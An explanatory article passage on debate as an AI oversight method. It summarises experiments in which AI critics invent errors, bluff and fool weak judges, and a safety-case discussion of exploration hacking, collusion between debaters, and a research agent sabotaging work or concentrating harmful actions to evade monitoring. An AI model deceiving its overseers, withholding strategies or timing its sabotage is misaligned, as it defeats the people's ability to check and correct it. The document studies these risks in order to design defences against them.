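Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could undo dishonesty present from the start. They instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer. At first it did, by making unexplained leaps or stating a conclusion that its working did not support. Sometimes it revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs.

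The researchers think this happened because solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. That supports the view that lying is harder, at least in mathematics. But the solver also recovered when it had no opponent, so the judge alone was enough to make it stop following the instruction. The critic mattered again later, when it protected the judge from reward hacking.

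Training to win did not make a dishonest critic honest. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, then told both debaters to mislead. The solver still learned to give right answers, and its peak accuracy was roughly the same as without the instructions. But the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them. Critics that weren't told to mislead also bluffed when the judge was weak, for example by making up quotations from the solution. Training to win doesn't discourage lies that win, and only the solver had an easier way to win.

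Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test. An instruction to lie is easy to unlearn, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently.

### When the debaters outgrow the judge

The judge in this experiment could solve 66.7% of the new problems by itself, not far behind the solver's peak of 74.7%. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the gap is much larger. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. On this scale, people would prefer a model with a 400-point lead about ten times out of eleven.

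The researchers had models of varying ability debate questions about common misconceptions, with other models as judges. More capable judges chose the right answer more often, but the debaters' ability made little difference. The pattern was similar for questions about hidden stories, although Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on such questions. On another set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

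Engels and colleagues then used the fitted trends to predict how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead. Their calculation allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every stage has to succeed.

| Task for the overseer | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
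| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The other methods have far lower success rates, but random play almost never succeeds in their games. At 51.7%, an honest debater's average payoff is only 2 × 0.517 − 1, or about +0.03. The success rate falls further towards 50% as the gap grows, so the verdicts would provide almost no training signal.

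This is a rough projection from simple trends. The debaters had not trained to win, and the debates did not use recursion to narrow the dispute to something a weak judge could check. The projection is therefore better evidence about what happens when a weak judge reads a whole debate than about theorists' protocols.

### What must hold besides an honest equilibrium

The guarantees proved for those protocols concern idealised players, and a developer needs reasons to trust a particular trained model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what such an argument would need. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The developer would have to show that:

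1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't do serious harm with so few errors.

An honest equilibrium supports only the second claim, and even that depends on the judge having few systematic errors for the debaters to exploit.

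#### Getting training to the equilibrium

Training can stop improving the debaters before they have found their best strategies. They may reach a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a very different strategy would. The evidence from Kenton and colleagues that both debaters had stopped improving is consistent with this, so it does not show that the critic had found the best way to expose errors.

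The main worry in the sketch is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. A debater might never use a particular argument, to keep people from learning about it. Its opponent, usually a copy of the same model, may hold back too. Kenton and colleagues likewise write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. They hope to start with models not yet misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that keeps them from learning to.

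The sketch proposes a test: keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not holding back better strategies. But her reward would also stay up if Bob were holding back, so the test works only if the extra training gets him to use his best objections. The sketch suggests several other methods, including examining the model's internal workings, but says that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

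#### Living with the remaining errors

A model could also behave well in training and differently in use. In the sketch, developers would therefore keep training the agent on debates about its actions while it works. This can correct a problem only after some errors have occurred, so it is suitable only where a few errors can't cause a disaster. For this reason, the developers would confine the agent to an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which it would send out a research paper and they would reset the system. They would use the paper only if it passed every debate in a series.

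Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in each session, 1% of its actions are harmful, and sabotage would take ten harmful actions in one session. The agent takes two harmful actions per session on average, and if they occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a session is less than one in 10,000. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could behave perfectly in four sessions out of five and take ten harmful actions in the fifth, and its overall rate would still be 1%. So besides a low average rate, the developer needs evidence that the agent can't concentrate its harmful actions in one session.
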